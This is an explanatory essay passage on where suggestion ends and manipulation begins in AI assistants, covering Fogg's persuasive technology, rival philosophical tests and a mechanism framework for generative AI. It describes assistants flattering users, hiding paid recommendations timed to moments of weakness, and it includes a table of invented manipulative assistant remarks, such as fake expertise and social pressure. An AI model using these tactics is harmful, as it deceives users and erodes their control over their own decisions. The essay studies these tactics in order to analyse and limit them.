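# Persuasive technology and the line between suggestion and manipulation in AI assistants

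## From persuasive technology to AI assistants

Persuasive technology means interactive systems designed to change what people think or do, such as a watch that buzzes when its wearer has sat still too long or a shopping site that counts down the minutes left on an offer. AI assistants are the newest case. They are conversational systems, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answer questions, give advice or carry out tasks. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce fluent replies. People ask assistants which phone to buy, whether to see a doctor and how to answer an angry email, and they often do what the assistant recommends.

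Much of that influence is welcome, since users come for advice. But the company behind an assistant may have its own interests, and a reply can push a user towards an option for reasons unrelated to the user's good. Researchers in computing, philosophy and psychology have tried to define where suggestion ends and manipulation begins, and to measure how much assistants can influence people by either. Governments have also taken up the question. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists influence and manipulation among the risks of malicious use and treats the loss of human autonomy as a separate risk.

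### Fogg's persuasive technology

B. J. Fogg, who directed the Persuasive Technology Laboratory at Stanford University, gave the field its first definitions. Fogg's textbook, *Persuasive Technology* (2003), defines persuasive technology as "any interactive computing system designed to change people's attitudes or behaviors". An early example is the Body Awareness Resource Network, a program from the late 1970s that taught adolescents about smoking, drugs and exercise to encourage healthier living. Few people built such systems until the internet spread in the late 1990s. The ideas then moved into business. MIT Technology Review (2010) reported that Fogg had taught many people who by then worked at Facebook and Google or had founded start-ups.

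In *Persuasive Computers*, Fogg (1998) makes intent part of the definition of persuasion. A rainstorm makes people buy umbrellas, but it does not persuade them, because no one intends that effect. On Fogg's account, machines have no intentions either, so a computer counts as persuasive only through the intentions of the people who make it, give it to others or use it. A maker might design a video game to teach children good health habits, a mother might give her son an electronic organiser to help him become more organised, and a user might buy a calorie counter in order to eat less.

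Fogg's definition of persuasion excludes coercion and deception. Coercion implies force, while persuasion, as *Persuasive Technology* explains, implies that the person changes voluntarily. Deception works by making people believe something false. Fogg's students, asked to find persuasion on the web, kept bringing back banner advertisements that reported false emergencies, such as a computer running out of resources, and that people clicked only because they believed them. Excluding coercion and deception gave the field a clear subject, but influence that uses neither force nor lies can still be objectionable, and Fogg's definition counts all of it as persuasion. Pacific Standard's *The Invisible, Manipulative Power of Persuasive Technology* quotes a critic of his approach, the researcher Knowles, who held that computing had never seriously examined whether its techniques of "persuasion" manipulate.

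Fogg also sorted computers by the role they play for the user. As a tool, a computer makes something easier or supplies information. A heart-rate monitor, for example, sounds an alarm when a runner's heart rate leaves a pre-set range. As a medium, a computer provides an experience. Visitors to a San Francisco museum could play HIV Roulette, in which they made imaginary choices about sex and saw how each would change their chances of infection. As a social actor, a computer offers something like a relationship. HB, a character on a children's CD-ROM, urged players to eat more fruit and vegetables and praised them when they did.

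The social role matters most for assistants. People respond to machines socially even when they know better. *Persuasive Technology* describes police being called to a house where a man was screaming death threats and finding him alone with his computer. Fogg thought such responses were probably automatic. Fogg and Clifford Nass had already tested whether flattery from a computer works as flattery from a person does. In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave them one of three kinds of feedback. Flattery from the computer broadly had the same effect, but the evidence is thin because each group had only about fourteen people.

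### The rules of 1999

In 1999 two writers asked what designers of such products owe the people who use them. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999), in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, judged an act of persuasion by its motives, its methods and its outcomes, and placed the blame for a bad one on people. If a slot machine with a gripping story entices gamblers to lose their savings, the fault lies with those who built and bought it, and partly with the gamblers. The machine bears none. They proposed eight rules, which in brief run as follows:

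1. The intended outcome must be one that would be ethical without the technology, or without any persuasion.
2. The motives must be ones that would be acceptable in ordinary persuasion between people.
3. The creators answer for every outcome that they could reasonably have predicted.
4. The product must respect users' privacy at least as much as its creators value their own.
5. A product that passes personal information to a third party needs close scrutiny.
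6. The creators should disclose their motives, methods and aims, unless openness would seriously damage a goal that is itself ethical.
7. The product must not misinform in order to persuade.
8. The creators should not try to persuade others of anything of which they would not agree to be persuaded themselves.

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander offered these rules as something like risk factors, so a design that breaks more of them is more likely to be wrong. Good intentions do not excuse breaking a rule. They imagined a bathroom scale that shows a teenage girl a weight lower than her real one, to protect her from an eating disorder. The motive is kind and the outcome may be good, but the scale breaks rule 7, and once she finds out, she may stop trusting such devices altogether.

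Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander called the eighth principle the golden rule of persuasion. Read strictly, it is weaker than it sounds, because it covers what designers would agree to be persuaded of, not the methods used. A designer who would gladly be persuaded to see a film might therefore approve a product that uses underhand methods to sell cinema tickets. The two supported the rule, however, with an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, asking designers to imagine choosing the guidelines for persuasion without knowing whether they would be the persuader or the person persuaded. Someone choosing in that position has reason to care about methods as well as ends.

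All eight rules suit a product whose messages somebody wrote in advance. A conscientious designer could check whether each of HB's lines about vegetables was true and fair before any child opened the CD-ROM. A language model composes its replies during the conversation. Its developers shape the general character of those replies, but no one at the company reads a particular reply before the user does, so no one can check it against the golden rule first.

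A language model may also persuade people without anyone intending it to. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, gives several reasons why a model might produce persuasive text: it may imitate persuasive writing in its training data, its developers may have rewarded it in later training for replies that win people over, or it may be following an instruction to persuade. Imitation, unlike an instruction, has no author whose motives one can examine. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes how the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, while checking a language model called LaMDA for discriminatory language in 2022, came to believe that it was sentient. Google did not intend to convince him of this, so by Fogg's definition no persuasion took place, and there was no motive to judge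 under rule 2.

Rule 3 applies better to AI assistants. A developer cannot foresee each reply, but can run a model through thousands of test conversations and count how often it flatters, frightens or misleads. A fault that appears in one conversation out of fifty is predictable in the sense the rule requires, even if nobody can say which conversation it will appear in. It is harder to decide who is responsible, because Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's "designer" is now several parties who can blame one another. One company may train the model, another may build an assistant on it, and a third may pay to have its product appear in the answers.

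### Suggestion, manipulation and their neighbours

The argument about assistants depends on a handful of words that everyday speech runs together.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Putting an option before someone who remains able to weigh it and refuse it | A friend proposes a walk after lunch |
| Nudge | A change in how options appear that makes people likelier to choose one of them and forbids none | A canteen puts the fruit at eye level and the cakes lower down |
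| Rational persuasion | Changing a mind by honest reasons and evidence that the person can examine | A mechanic shows a driver the worn brake pad and explains the danger |
| Manipulation | Objectionable influence that is neither force nor honest reasoning | A father tells his grown daughter that she would come home for the holidays if she loved him |
| Deception | Deliberately causing a false belief | A seller winds back the mileage on a used car |
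| Coercion | Making people act against their will by a threat | A robber points a gun at a bank teller and demands the money |

Coercion is the easiest to recognise and manipulation the hardest. The robber is a stock example of coercion, also used in New World Encyclopedia's *Coercion*. Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) counts flattery, nagging, emotional blackmail and playing on emotions among the ordinary forms of manipulation, and it is not obvious what they share. Philosophers disagree over whether influence becomes manipulative by being hidden, by bypassing a person's reason, or in some other way. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a chapter surveying the philosophy, raises the suspicion that no definition will capture manipulation.

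The same tactic can be manipulative in one case and not in another. The father above uses guilt, and most people would call that manipulative. But suppose his daughter were about to do something seriously immoral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that making someone feel guilty about wanting to do such a thing may not be manipulation, because the guilt fits the facts. Jones and Bergen observe that even honest evidence can fall somewhere between reasoning and manipulation when a speaker says only true things but picks just the ones that help the case.

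Two of the terms, suggestion and nudge, describe the form of influence, not whether it is honest. The friend who proposes a walk may want company, or may want the house empty for an hour. Writers also disagree about what counts as "persuasion". For Fogg, a false-alarm banner does not. Jones and Bergen use the word for any appeal to a person's thinking that the person could in principle resist, so they count manipulation as a kind of persuasion and deception as a kind of manipulation. An experiment that finds a model "persuasive" may therefore have measured good arguments, manipulation or both, and the only way to know is to read what the model wrote.

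### What an assistant adds

HB could deliver only the lines on the disc, whereas an assistant can ask what is wrong, listen to an objection and answer it. Jones and Bergen point out that a conversational system can ask users for information and hold back an argument until it has learned enough about them to present it well. Many assistants also remember earlier conversations. On Thursday, an assistant can bring up a film the user mentioned on Monday, together with a complaint about work the user made in between.

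Assistants also have a human manner. They apologise, sympathise and make small jokes, and people who shouted at silent desktop machines will probably be moved by one that replies kindly. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, contrasts this with a billboard or a used-car salesman. The customer knows that the salesman wants the sale and can walk away, whereas the assistant may sound like a trusted friend. Lachman adds that no watchdog sees a pitch made in a private conversation, and concludes that such messages are impossible to police. That goes too far, since outside testers can pose as users and record what an assistant tells them, although they cannot see what it tells other people.

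Users cannot see the whole conversation. Before it begins, the company that deploys an assistant usually gives the model a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions about its tone, its tasks and what it should or should not mention. Two shops might run their assistants on the same model but with different prompts, so that each assistant favours its own shop's goods. A shop can change the advice every customer receives by editing one sentence of the prompt, and customers may see no sign of the change.

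A newspaper prints its advertisements apart from its articles, and a search engine can put paid results in labelled slots, but an assistant delivers everything in the same voice. Burtell and Woodside imagine a user who asks a chatbot companion what to have for dinner and gets the name of a restaurant that pays for "airtime". The reply is both an answer and an advertisement, and the user cannot tell how much of it is which. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander described the same problem in 1999, using the example of home finance software whose makers had agreed to promote certain companies' shares. That software dealt only with money, but a general assistant can also promote restaurants, medicines and political candidates this way.

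A neutral word for all of this is steering, which means any systematic push by an assistant towards one option, whether or not it counts as manipulation. Jones and Bergen are cautious about how strong that push can be. Language models may turn out to persuade no better than skilled people already do, messages from opposing sides may cancel out, and some studies of tailored messages found only a limited advantage. The features that make steering possible also make an assistant useful, such as the memory it needs to give reminders.

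### One cinema ticket, three versions

Suppose a user tells an assistant on Thursday evening that they are worn out after a long day. The assistant offers to book them a ticket for a film showing nearby at eight.

In Version A, the user asked on Monday to be reminded of this film before it left the cinema. Nobody has paid for the offer.

In Version B, the cinema pays for the offer, and the assistant labels it as an advertisement.

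In Version C, the cinema pays and the assistant does not disclose the payment. The system also holds the offer back until the user sounds tired, because tired people are more likely to agree.

The original version of this example appeared in a December 2024 University of Cambridge release about the work of Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn. In it, an AI assistant mentions that the user had felt overworked and offers to book "that movie ticket we'd talked about". Chaudhary and Penn use the example to illustrate what they call the intention economy, a market in signals of what people plan or want to do.

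Versions A and C can be word-for-word identical on the screen. They differ in the history of the conversation and in a contract that the user has never seen. Versions A and B are both suggestions in the ordinary sense. In Fogg's terms, the intent behind Version A is the user's own, like that of the dieter with the calorie counter. The intent behind Version B is the cinema's, but the user knows this and can discount the offer, as people do with any advertisement.

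Version C breaks the 1999 rule on disclosure, and if the cinema learns that the user was tired, it also conflicts with the rule on third parties. It doesn't break the rule against misinforming, at least on a literal reading, because the film exists, the price is correct and the seat is free. If the user has a false belief, it is that the assistant made the offer for the user's benefit, which the assistant never said.

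Timing alone does not make Version C objectionable. Designers have long regarded good timing as a virtue. *Persuasive Technology* looked forward to commercial offers that reach people when they have a need and can act on it, and *Toward a Systematic Understanding of Suggestion* describes a class of "suggestion technologies" that step in at the opportune moment. A reminder that arrives on a free evening is better than one that arrives during a meeting. Version C is troubling because the system picks the moment when the user is least inclined to think the offer over. It is still harder to judge than a scam that empties the user's bank account, because the user may go, enjoy the film and sleep well.

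### How an experiment isolates influence

Whether Version C sells more tickets than Version B is a factual question, but sales records from the two would not answer it. Users who received the hidden offer were tired, perhaps because it was Friday, when people go to the cinema anyway. The records would not separate the effect of the offer from the effect of the day.

A randomised experiment separates the effect of the offer from the effects of other differences between users. The researchers in effect toss a coin to decide whether each user gets Version B or Version C. With enough users, the two groups will be alike on average in their tiredness, income, love of films and everything else, including things no one thought to measure. If one group then buys clearly more tickets, the offer is the only systematic difference that could explain it.

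Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of the Version B group buy a ticket and 42% of the Version C group do. The gap is 12 percentage points, or 12 more buyers in every 100 users. It is also a 40% increase in sales, because 12 is 40% of 30. Both descriptions are true, but the second sounds far more dramatic, and it would be the same if the share of buyers had risen from 3% to 4.2%.

Chance can also produce a gap, so the size of the groups matters. With 500 users in each group, the usual 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true gap, is about 6 to 18 points. With 50 in each, the same percentages would give an interval running from a 7-point loss to a 31-point gain, which is so wide that the experiment would have shown very little.

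The comparison also has to match the question. Versions B and C differ in both label and timing, so a difference in their results could come from either. Separating the two effects would take four groups: labelled and well timed, labelled and randomly timed, hidden and well timed, and hidden and randomly timed. A similar limit applies to real studies. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In one experiment, as described in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, participants read about a personal conflict and a reply from either a flattering model or one instructed to be critical but polite. They then answered as the person in the story, rating whether they were in the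 right and whether they would try to mend the relationship. The difference between the groups is the effect of flattery compared with criticism. Comparing flattery with no advice would have required another group that read only the story.

A randomised experiment can therefore show that an assistant steers people, and by how much on average, but it cannot show by itself that the steering is manipulation. An assistant that gave users three good, honest reasons to see the film might sell as many tickets as Version C.

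## Two philosophical tests: hidden influence and bypassed reasoning

Most discussion of how to distinguish manipulation from honest influence centres on two tests. The first counts influence as manipulative when the person being influenced cannot see it. The second counts it as manipulative when it bypasses or impairs the person's reasoning. Both tests distinguish a swindle from honest advice, but they give different results for guilt trips, canteens arranged to encourage healthy eating, and advertisements in which every sentence is true. An AI assistant can do something similar to all three.

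### Manipulation as hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) imagine a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work longer hours. She can argue that shoppers stay out late in summer, so late shifts would bring in more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. If neither works, she can threaten to sack anyone who refuses. The argument and the pay are persuasion, while the threat is coercion for staff who cannot afford to lose the job. All three are in the open, so even staff who give in to the threat know they had no acceptable choice and can explain this afterwards.

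Victims of manipulation cannot explain their decisions, because they never saw what influenced them. Susser and colleagues therefore define manipulation as a hidden influence that someone deliberately imposes on another person's decision-making. It usually exploits a weakness, which may be nearly universal, such as giving too much weight to the first price mentioned, or particular to one person, such as a fear of being left out. An influence that fits a person's weaknesses more closely is likely to work better and should cause more concern. But only the hiddenness is strictly necessary. Lying counts as manipulation because it hides the facts, and a true statement can also be manipulative if its purpose is hidden.

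Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that hidden influence matters because it damages autonomy, a person's capacity to make decisions that are meaningfully their own. On their account, autonomous people can think a choice through and act on the result, and can accept their reasons as their own if they stop to reflect. Everyone's decisions are influenced, but someone who knows that a friend badly wants company at the cinema can decide how much weight, if any, to give that. People cannot do this with an influence they do not know about, so they may end up pursuing someone else's ends, for reasons they would not recognise.

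On this view, people can be manipulated even when they would have made the same choice anyway, because manipulation interferes with how they decide. Manipulation can also leave people better off. In *Online Manipulation*, a martini lover plans an evening of drinking while agreeing that it is a bad idea. Friends who know that this person worries about gaining weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where the drinker will see them. The drinker reads them and stays sober. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, although the decision was better by the drinker's own standards. They compare well-meant manipulation to a lifelong bad habit vanishing overnight, which would leave its owner glad but also confused and suspicious about the cause. They hold that manipulation always does some harm, though the benefit may sometimes outweigh it, as when manipulation is the only way to save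 a life.

That is a severe judgement on sharing a few links, since the articles were presumably accurate and the drinker read and thought about them. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to the theory, also disputes its premise that manipulation reduces autonomy. It argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so only empirical testing could show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

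### What has to be hidden

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea of the nudge with Richard Thaler, objected to the hidden-influence account because almost every influence has some hidden part. For example, a government might put frightening pictures of diseased smokers on cigarette packets without explaining the psychology that makes them work. If that omission made the pictures manipulative, hardly any warning would be free of manipulation. If it didn't, defenders of the account would have to say what must be disclosed.

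Susser and colleagues reply that people can depend on reliable assumptions. A smoker who sees the picture understands roughly that health officials are using information and disgust to get fewer people to smoke. Not knowing the detailed psychology does not mislead the smoker. But suppose the alcohol industry had bribed the officials, hoping that people who gave up cigarettes would drink more. The packet would look the same, but the smoker's assumption about its purpose would be false, and the public would rightly feel manipulated.

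So the act of influence can be visible while the aim is hidden. The mechanism can also be hidden. In another version of the dealership story, the manager threatens her staff with a convincing but fake gun. They know that she is influencing them and what she wants, but they are wrong about how she is doing it, since the threat is empty. Hiding any one of the act, the aim or the mechanism can be enough, provided that it defeats an assumption people normally and reasonably rely on.

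The ride-hailing company Uber showed drivers maps that mixed current demand with predicted demand. Susser and colleagues call this clearly manipulative because it misled drivers about where the work was. The app also lined up the next passenger before the current ride had ended. This exploited people's need for time to decide whether to keep working, but it is not obviously manipulative because drivers could see what was happening. Uber also told drivers who tried to log off that they were, say, ten dollars short of some arbitrary total. These messages were not obviously manipulative either, but they would be if Uber secretly timed them to the days when a driver's bills fell due.

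The appeal to assumptions answers Sunstein's objection, but it makes the account's verdicts depend on what people take for granted. If assistants slipped paid recommendations into their answers so often that everyone came to expect it, an unlabelled advertisement would contradict no assumption and would be hard to call hidden, even though the advertisement itself had not changed. One could answer that people must be *entitled* to make the assumption. Susser and colleagues lean that way when they say that people ought to be able to assume that nobody is secretly meddling with their choices. This answer is sensible, but it requires a moral judgement about what assistants owe their users, and observing what users notice cannot settle that.

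### The guilt trip in plain sight

Guilt trips are the hardest test for the hidden-influence account. Suppose a father tells his grown daughter that she would come home for the holidays if she loved him, and she books the train. He is hiding very little, and she may have predicted the sentence to her brother before he called. Most people would still say that he manipulated her. The philosopher Robert Noggle's entry on manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about nagging and peer pressure, which it says are difficult not to notice.

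Susser and colleagues answer with a dilemma. If the daughter cannot resist the guilt, her father has coerced her. If she can resist and goes anyway, she has acted on a bad reason, but she saw the reason for what it was and the decision is hers. They say the same of a variant of the martini case, in which the friends simply parade the finest drinks in front of someone who shouldn't drink. They also apply it to a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which an employee openly tries to make a recovering alcoholic relapse in order to beat him or her to a promotion.

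In their shorter article, Susser and colleagues offer another explanation. They suspect that most open guilt trips are hidden ones that failed. The father meant to influence his daughter's feelings without her noticing, but she noticed. He deserves to be called manipulative because he tried, but strictly speaking he did not manipulate her.

Neither reply is fully convincing. The dilemma leaves out the many cases in which a person could resist, but only by putting up with something unpleasant, such as a week of sulking. One family of theories locates manipulation in these cases, as pressure too weak to count as coercion. The other reply calls the father's trick a failed attempt, but the attempt worked, because his daughter took the train home. If the trick itself failed, something else brought her home, and the obvious candidate is the guilt.

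Some philosophers have adopted a narrower claim, that only the manipulator's intentions need to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield as defending versions of it. This claim accounts for a father who poses as merely lonely when he wants to win an argument with his ex-wife about where the children spend Christmas, but not for Gorin's office example, in which both colleagues know exactly what the drinks are for.

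A defender of the hidden-influence test can still say that ordinary speech is too loose and that these cases need another name. This is a smaller concession than it seems, because influence that isn't manipulation can still be unacceptable. Susser and colleagues say that Uber's queue of passengers, for example, may be wrong on other grounds even if it isn't manipulative. But a company that wants to know whether its assistant may make users feel guilty about logging off gets little help from a definition under which this isn't manipulation as long as users notice it.

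### Manipulation as damaged reasoning

The rival test starts from the common idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Its more promising versions look for damaged reasoning, because requiring reasoning to be absent would exclude too many cases. As Noggle points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a subliminal message that made people buy a drink without any thought would certainly bypass reason, if such messages worked as well as people imagine. But people who exaggerate, flatter or sulk leave their targets still reasoning, only less well than they otherwise would.

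Noggle has worked on such a version since the 1990s. Susser and colleagues describe and then criticise its early form, in which people have three psychological levers: beliefs, desires and emotions. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, desires should aim at things the person has reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means moving one of these levers away from its ideal, as a lie does to belief, a temptation to desire and a scare story to emotion.

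In Noggle's early account, the ideal that counts is the one the influencer believes in. A friend who raves about a dull film, sincerely thinking it a masterpiece, is mistaken but not manipulative. Werner (2024) names this family of theories after that feature in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. The philosopher Anne Barnhill prefers to judge influence by what is really in the target's interest, which would make the friend's sincerity matter less.

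Noggle's 2025 book offers a simpler version of the idea, the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. Noggle argues that all the ordinary forms of manipulation share this feature. Manipulators can exploit well-known biases in human judgement and the habit of choosing a smaller good now over a larger one later. Because mistakes are bad, manipulation is always wrong unless something outweighs it, as may happen in an extreme situation. The worst cases also damage people's welfare and autonomy, but on this account influence can be manipulative without doing either.

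The Mistake Account easily explains the father's case. His daughter feels guiltier than the facts warrant, and she may still feel that way after she sees where the guilt came from. People can make a mistake while knowing it is one, as when they overeat.

Nagging is a harder case. A parent who buys an ice cream to stop a child's whining may have correctly judged that ten minutes of peace is worth the money, so it is not obvious what mistake the parent has made. Noggle could point to the lure of immediate relief, since giving in now may lead to a summer of whining. But then nagging would be manipulation only when the parent misjudges that trade-off, and otherwise it would just be a nuisance that people are willing to pay to stop.

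The two martini evenings show how far the accounts diverge. When the friends parade the drinks, they stir up a desire that the drinker has good reason not to have, so by Noggle's early test they manipulate. For Susser and colleagues this is not manipulation, because the drinker can see what the friends are doing. When the other friends quietly post the articles about calories, the influence is hidden, so for Susser and colleagues it is manipulation. But the articles bring the drinker's beliefs closer to the truth and the drinker's choice closer to what the drinker wanted all along, so it is not manipulation on Noggle's account unless the drinker's false impression that the posts were casual counts as the mistake.

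In the abstract of *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2016) described influence as manipulative if it did not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Susser and colleagues objected to the word "sufficiently". They argued that how much engagement is enough is a moral question, which creates a problem in a case Sunstein himself allows, tricking a kidnapper to free the victim. If the trick is justified, then it seems to have engaged the kidnapper's capacity for reflection as much as it should have, and so there was no manipulation to justify.

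*Defining Manipulation*, the first chapter of Sunstein's 2025 book, instead describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". This wording removes the question of quantity, but leaves a judgement to make about what respect requires. Sunstein also separates whether an act is manipulative from whether it is wrong. For example, a doctor can be right to manipulate a patient to prevent a serious illness. Tricking the kidnapper is likewise acceptable, even though it does not respect the kidnapper's capacity for reflection. Sunstein does not claim that the definition covers every case, and doubts that any single definition could.

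People who don't have time to think often make mistakes, but not always. Suppose a shopping site fills the screen with a flashing clock to announce that its sale ends at midnight, which is true. A customer buys a good coat at a good price without considering whether to buy a coat at all. The customer may not have made a mistake, since the deadline was real and the coat was worth having. But if the designer chose the clock because it stops people from thinking, they treated customers' capacity to deliberate as an obstacle, which Sunstein's definition condemns.

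### Honest feeling, nudges and selected facts

Neither Noggle nor Sunstein has to say that a doctor who alarms a patient about a suspicious lump is manipulating the patient, as they would if only calm argument respected reason. On Noggle's account, the question is whether the emotion suits the situation, and fear suits a suspicious lump. The frightening cigarette packet also passes this test, as long as the pictures show the harms of smoking and their severity accurately. A campaign that made people equally afraid of a harmless sweetener would fail it.

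Many appeals to feeling are harder to check against the facts. Sunstein recalls a scene from *Mad Men* in which an advertising man pitches a slide projector to Kodak. He shows pictures of his own family, which has since broken up, and calls the projector a time machine that takes people back to a place where they know they are loved. The clients cancel their meetings with his competitors. He has told no lie about the projector, and family slides do make people nostalgic. Sensible people could disagree about whether that much nostalgia is appropriate when buying a machine, and the Mistake Account gives no way to measure how much is appropriate.

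Hiddenness is easier to judge here. The Kodak clients knew they were hearing a sales pitch. By contrast, Sunstein also describes a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week without telling them. Some saw fewer positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones, and their own posts shifted the same way. We can tell that Facebook's influence on their moods was hidden without deciding how sad they should have been.

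The accounts split differently over nudges. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die. Both figures are true. Defenders of nudging say that the surgeon has to present the risk one way or the other, so choosing the more encouraging way cannot be manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with an example. A man on his way to a job interview is riding a subway car so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into one another, and he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was unavoidable does not excuse what he did.

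So the surgeon's choice of words needs defending on other grounds. A supporter of the Mistake Account would ask how the words affect the patient's judgement. Hearing the survival rate may help an overly frightened patient see the risk in proportion, but it could falsely reassure a patient who was already too relaxed. Sunstein (2025) instead appeals to openness, arguing in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2* that a convincing ethical objection to a nudge is less likely when its ends are legitimate and it is fully transparent and open to public scrutiny. His definition of manipulation does not require hidden influence, but his account of which nudges are safe still depends partly on whether they are hidden.

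Susser and colleagues sort nudges by whether they are hidden and whether they exploit a weakness or correct one. By this test, nutrition labels are fine because shoppers can see them and the labels help them think. Placing fruit at eye level in a canteen is "plausibly manipulative" because it works outside the diner's awareness and relies on a bias towards whatever is easiest to reach, though the good it does may still justify it. Many people will find it strange to call this manipulation. The Mistake Account explains why, since a diner who takes an apple because it was nearer has usually made no real mistake.

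A selection of true facts can mislead. Two of the test cases in Sunstein's first chapter work this way. In one, a property company gets prospective tenants to focus on the monthly rent rather than the very high costs of electricity, water and repairs. Even if the tenants reason well from the figures they have, they end up with a false belief about what the flat will cost. In the other, a politician's advertisement quotes an opponent accurately but out of context, over terrifying music. Sunstein calls it deception without lying when an airline advertises a ticket at "just $199" and leaves out fees that bring it to $299.

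It is harder to say what is wrong when the selection leaves no false belief behind. Minnesota told its residents that 90% of them paid their taxes, hoping the other 10% would follow. Susser and colleagues think this may have been manipulative, depending on how the state conveyed it, because the purpose of the true figure may have been hidden. Under the Mistake Account, it might be the opposite of manipulation, because the figure would have corrected any tax dodgers who had been telling themselves that everybody cheats.

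No answer can include everything, so leaving things out cannot be manipulation in itself. The test is whether the selection gives people a wrong idea of the choice in front of them, which depends partly on who is speaking. Jurors know that a defence lawyer will give them one side of the story, and they wait to hear the other. Someone who asks an assistant which of two phones to buy expects a comparison, so a list of true points in favour of one phone could mislead them, even if the same list could be fair coming from a salesperson.

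### A framework for generative AI

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, turned the idea of damaged reasoning into something developers could use. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Susser was a co-author. The paper uses "persuasion" as broadly as Jones and Bergen do and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. In both, a model's output is likely to change or strengthen what users believe, prefer or do. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken users' control over their decisions or the quality of those decisions.

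El-Sayed and colleagues introduce manipulation by quoting the hidden-influence definition, which requires the influence to be intentional and covert. Their own working definition of a manipulative output includes neither condition. The word "likely" in it is important because a tester can estimate how a model's reply is likely to affect a reader, but cannot examine a motive behind it.

They also borrow the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between manipulation that bypasses reason, by working outside a person's awareness, and manipulation that counters reason, by stirring up an emotion or desire that the person is well aware of but that pulls against their better judgement. The father's guilt trip counters reason. So the framework, which Susser co-wrote, counts some open influence as manipulation, which the hidden-influence account rules out.

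El-Sayed and colleagues list six mechanisms by which a model can persuade, and several features that contribute to each. They based the list on published research and workshops with academics in several fields, and present it as a starting point. They also rank the mechanisms by the risk that each one harms the user's decision-making process, whatever the user ends up doing. The remarks in the table are invented, and all concern a cinema ticket.

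| Mechanism | Features that contribute to it | What an assistant might say | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and rapport | Politeness, praise, claims of shared interests, agreeing with the user | "You have such good taste in films, and it's so close to mine." | Intermediate |
| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | Saying "I", having a name or a role, simulated feelings, a human-sounding voice | "I've been looking forward to telling you about this one all day." | Intermediate |
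| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to the user's preferences, views, personality or mood | "You like slow films and hate driving, and this one is slow and five minutes' walk away." | Lower |
| Deception and lack of transparency | Believable falsehoods, unmarked synthetic content, fake expertise, posing as a human | "I was a film critic for twenty years, and this is the best thriller I've seen." | Higher |
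| Manipulative strategies | Social pressure, scaremongering, gaslighting (making people doubt their own sense of reality), threats, empty promises | "All your friends have seen it. They'll think you can't be bothered with them." | Higher |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, anchoring on a first figure, decoy options, framing, cherry-picked facts | "I've put you down for the eight o'clock showing. Tell me if you'd rather not." | Intermediate |

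Most of these mechanisms can serve honest persuasion too. People are more easily persuaded by someone they trust, whether the argument is good or bad. Personalisation can even be a duty. If a user has a history of burnout, an honest case for taking a break should mention it. But a manipulator can use the same knowledge to choose which fear to exploit, so personalisation carries little risk alone but makes the more dangerous mechanisms work better. The paper's example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

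Testers can therefore use the list to decide where to look, but a match does not settle whether a reply is manipulative. The remark about slow films in the table is personalised and, if the facts are right, entirely reasonable. The one about the critic's career is false in a way that any reader could condemn without a theory. The "manipulative strategies" category is a little circular, since it collects techniques that people already recognise as manipulation without explaining what makes them manipulative. That may be good enough for developers. El-Sayed and colleagues wanted definitions and categories precise enough for people, or another language model, to use in flagging suspect replies. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports later experiments by Google DeepMind, builds on the same framework and cites Noggle's phrase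 for what manipulation produces, a "faulty mental state".

### The tests applied to the three tickets

Version A, the reminder the user requested on Monday, easily passes both tests. The user may have forgotten requesting it, but could find out why the offer appeared by asking the assistant. The offer creates no false belief and leaves the user time to decide.

Version B, the labelled advertisement, also passes as described. But the label discloses only the payment, and the two tests can disagree once the advertisement's wording is specified. Suppose it reads, "You've given everyone else your whole week. Don't you deserve one evening?" For Susser and colleagues, this is an ordinary open appeal that the user can accept or ignore. Noggle would ask whether the self-pity suits the facts. If the user has had a quiet week and has an exam in the morning, the advertisement fails Noggle's test despite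 the label.

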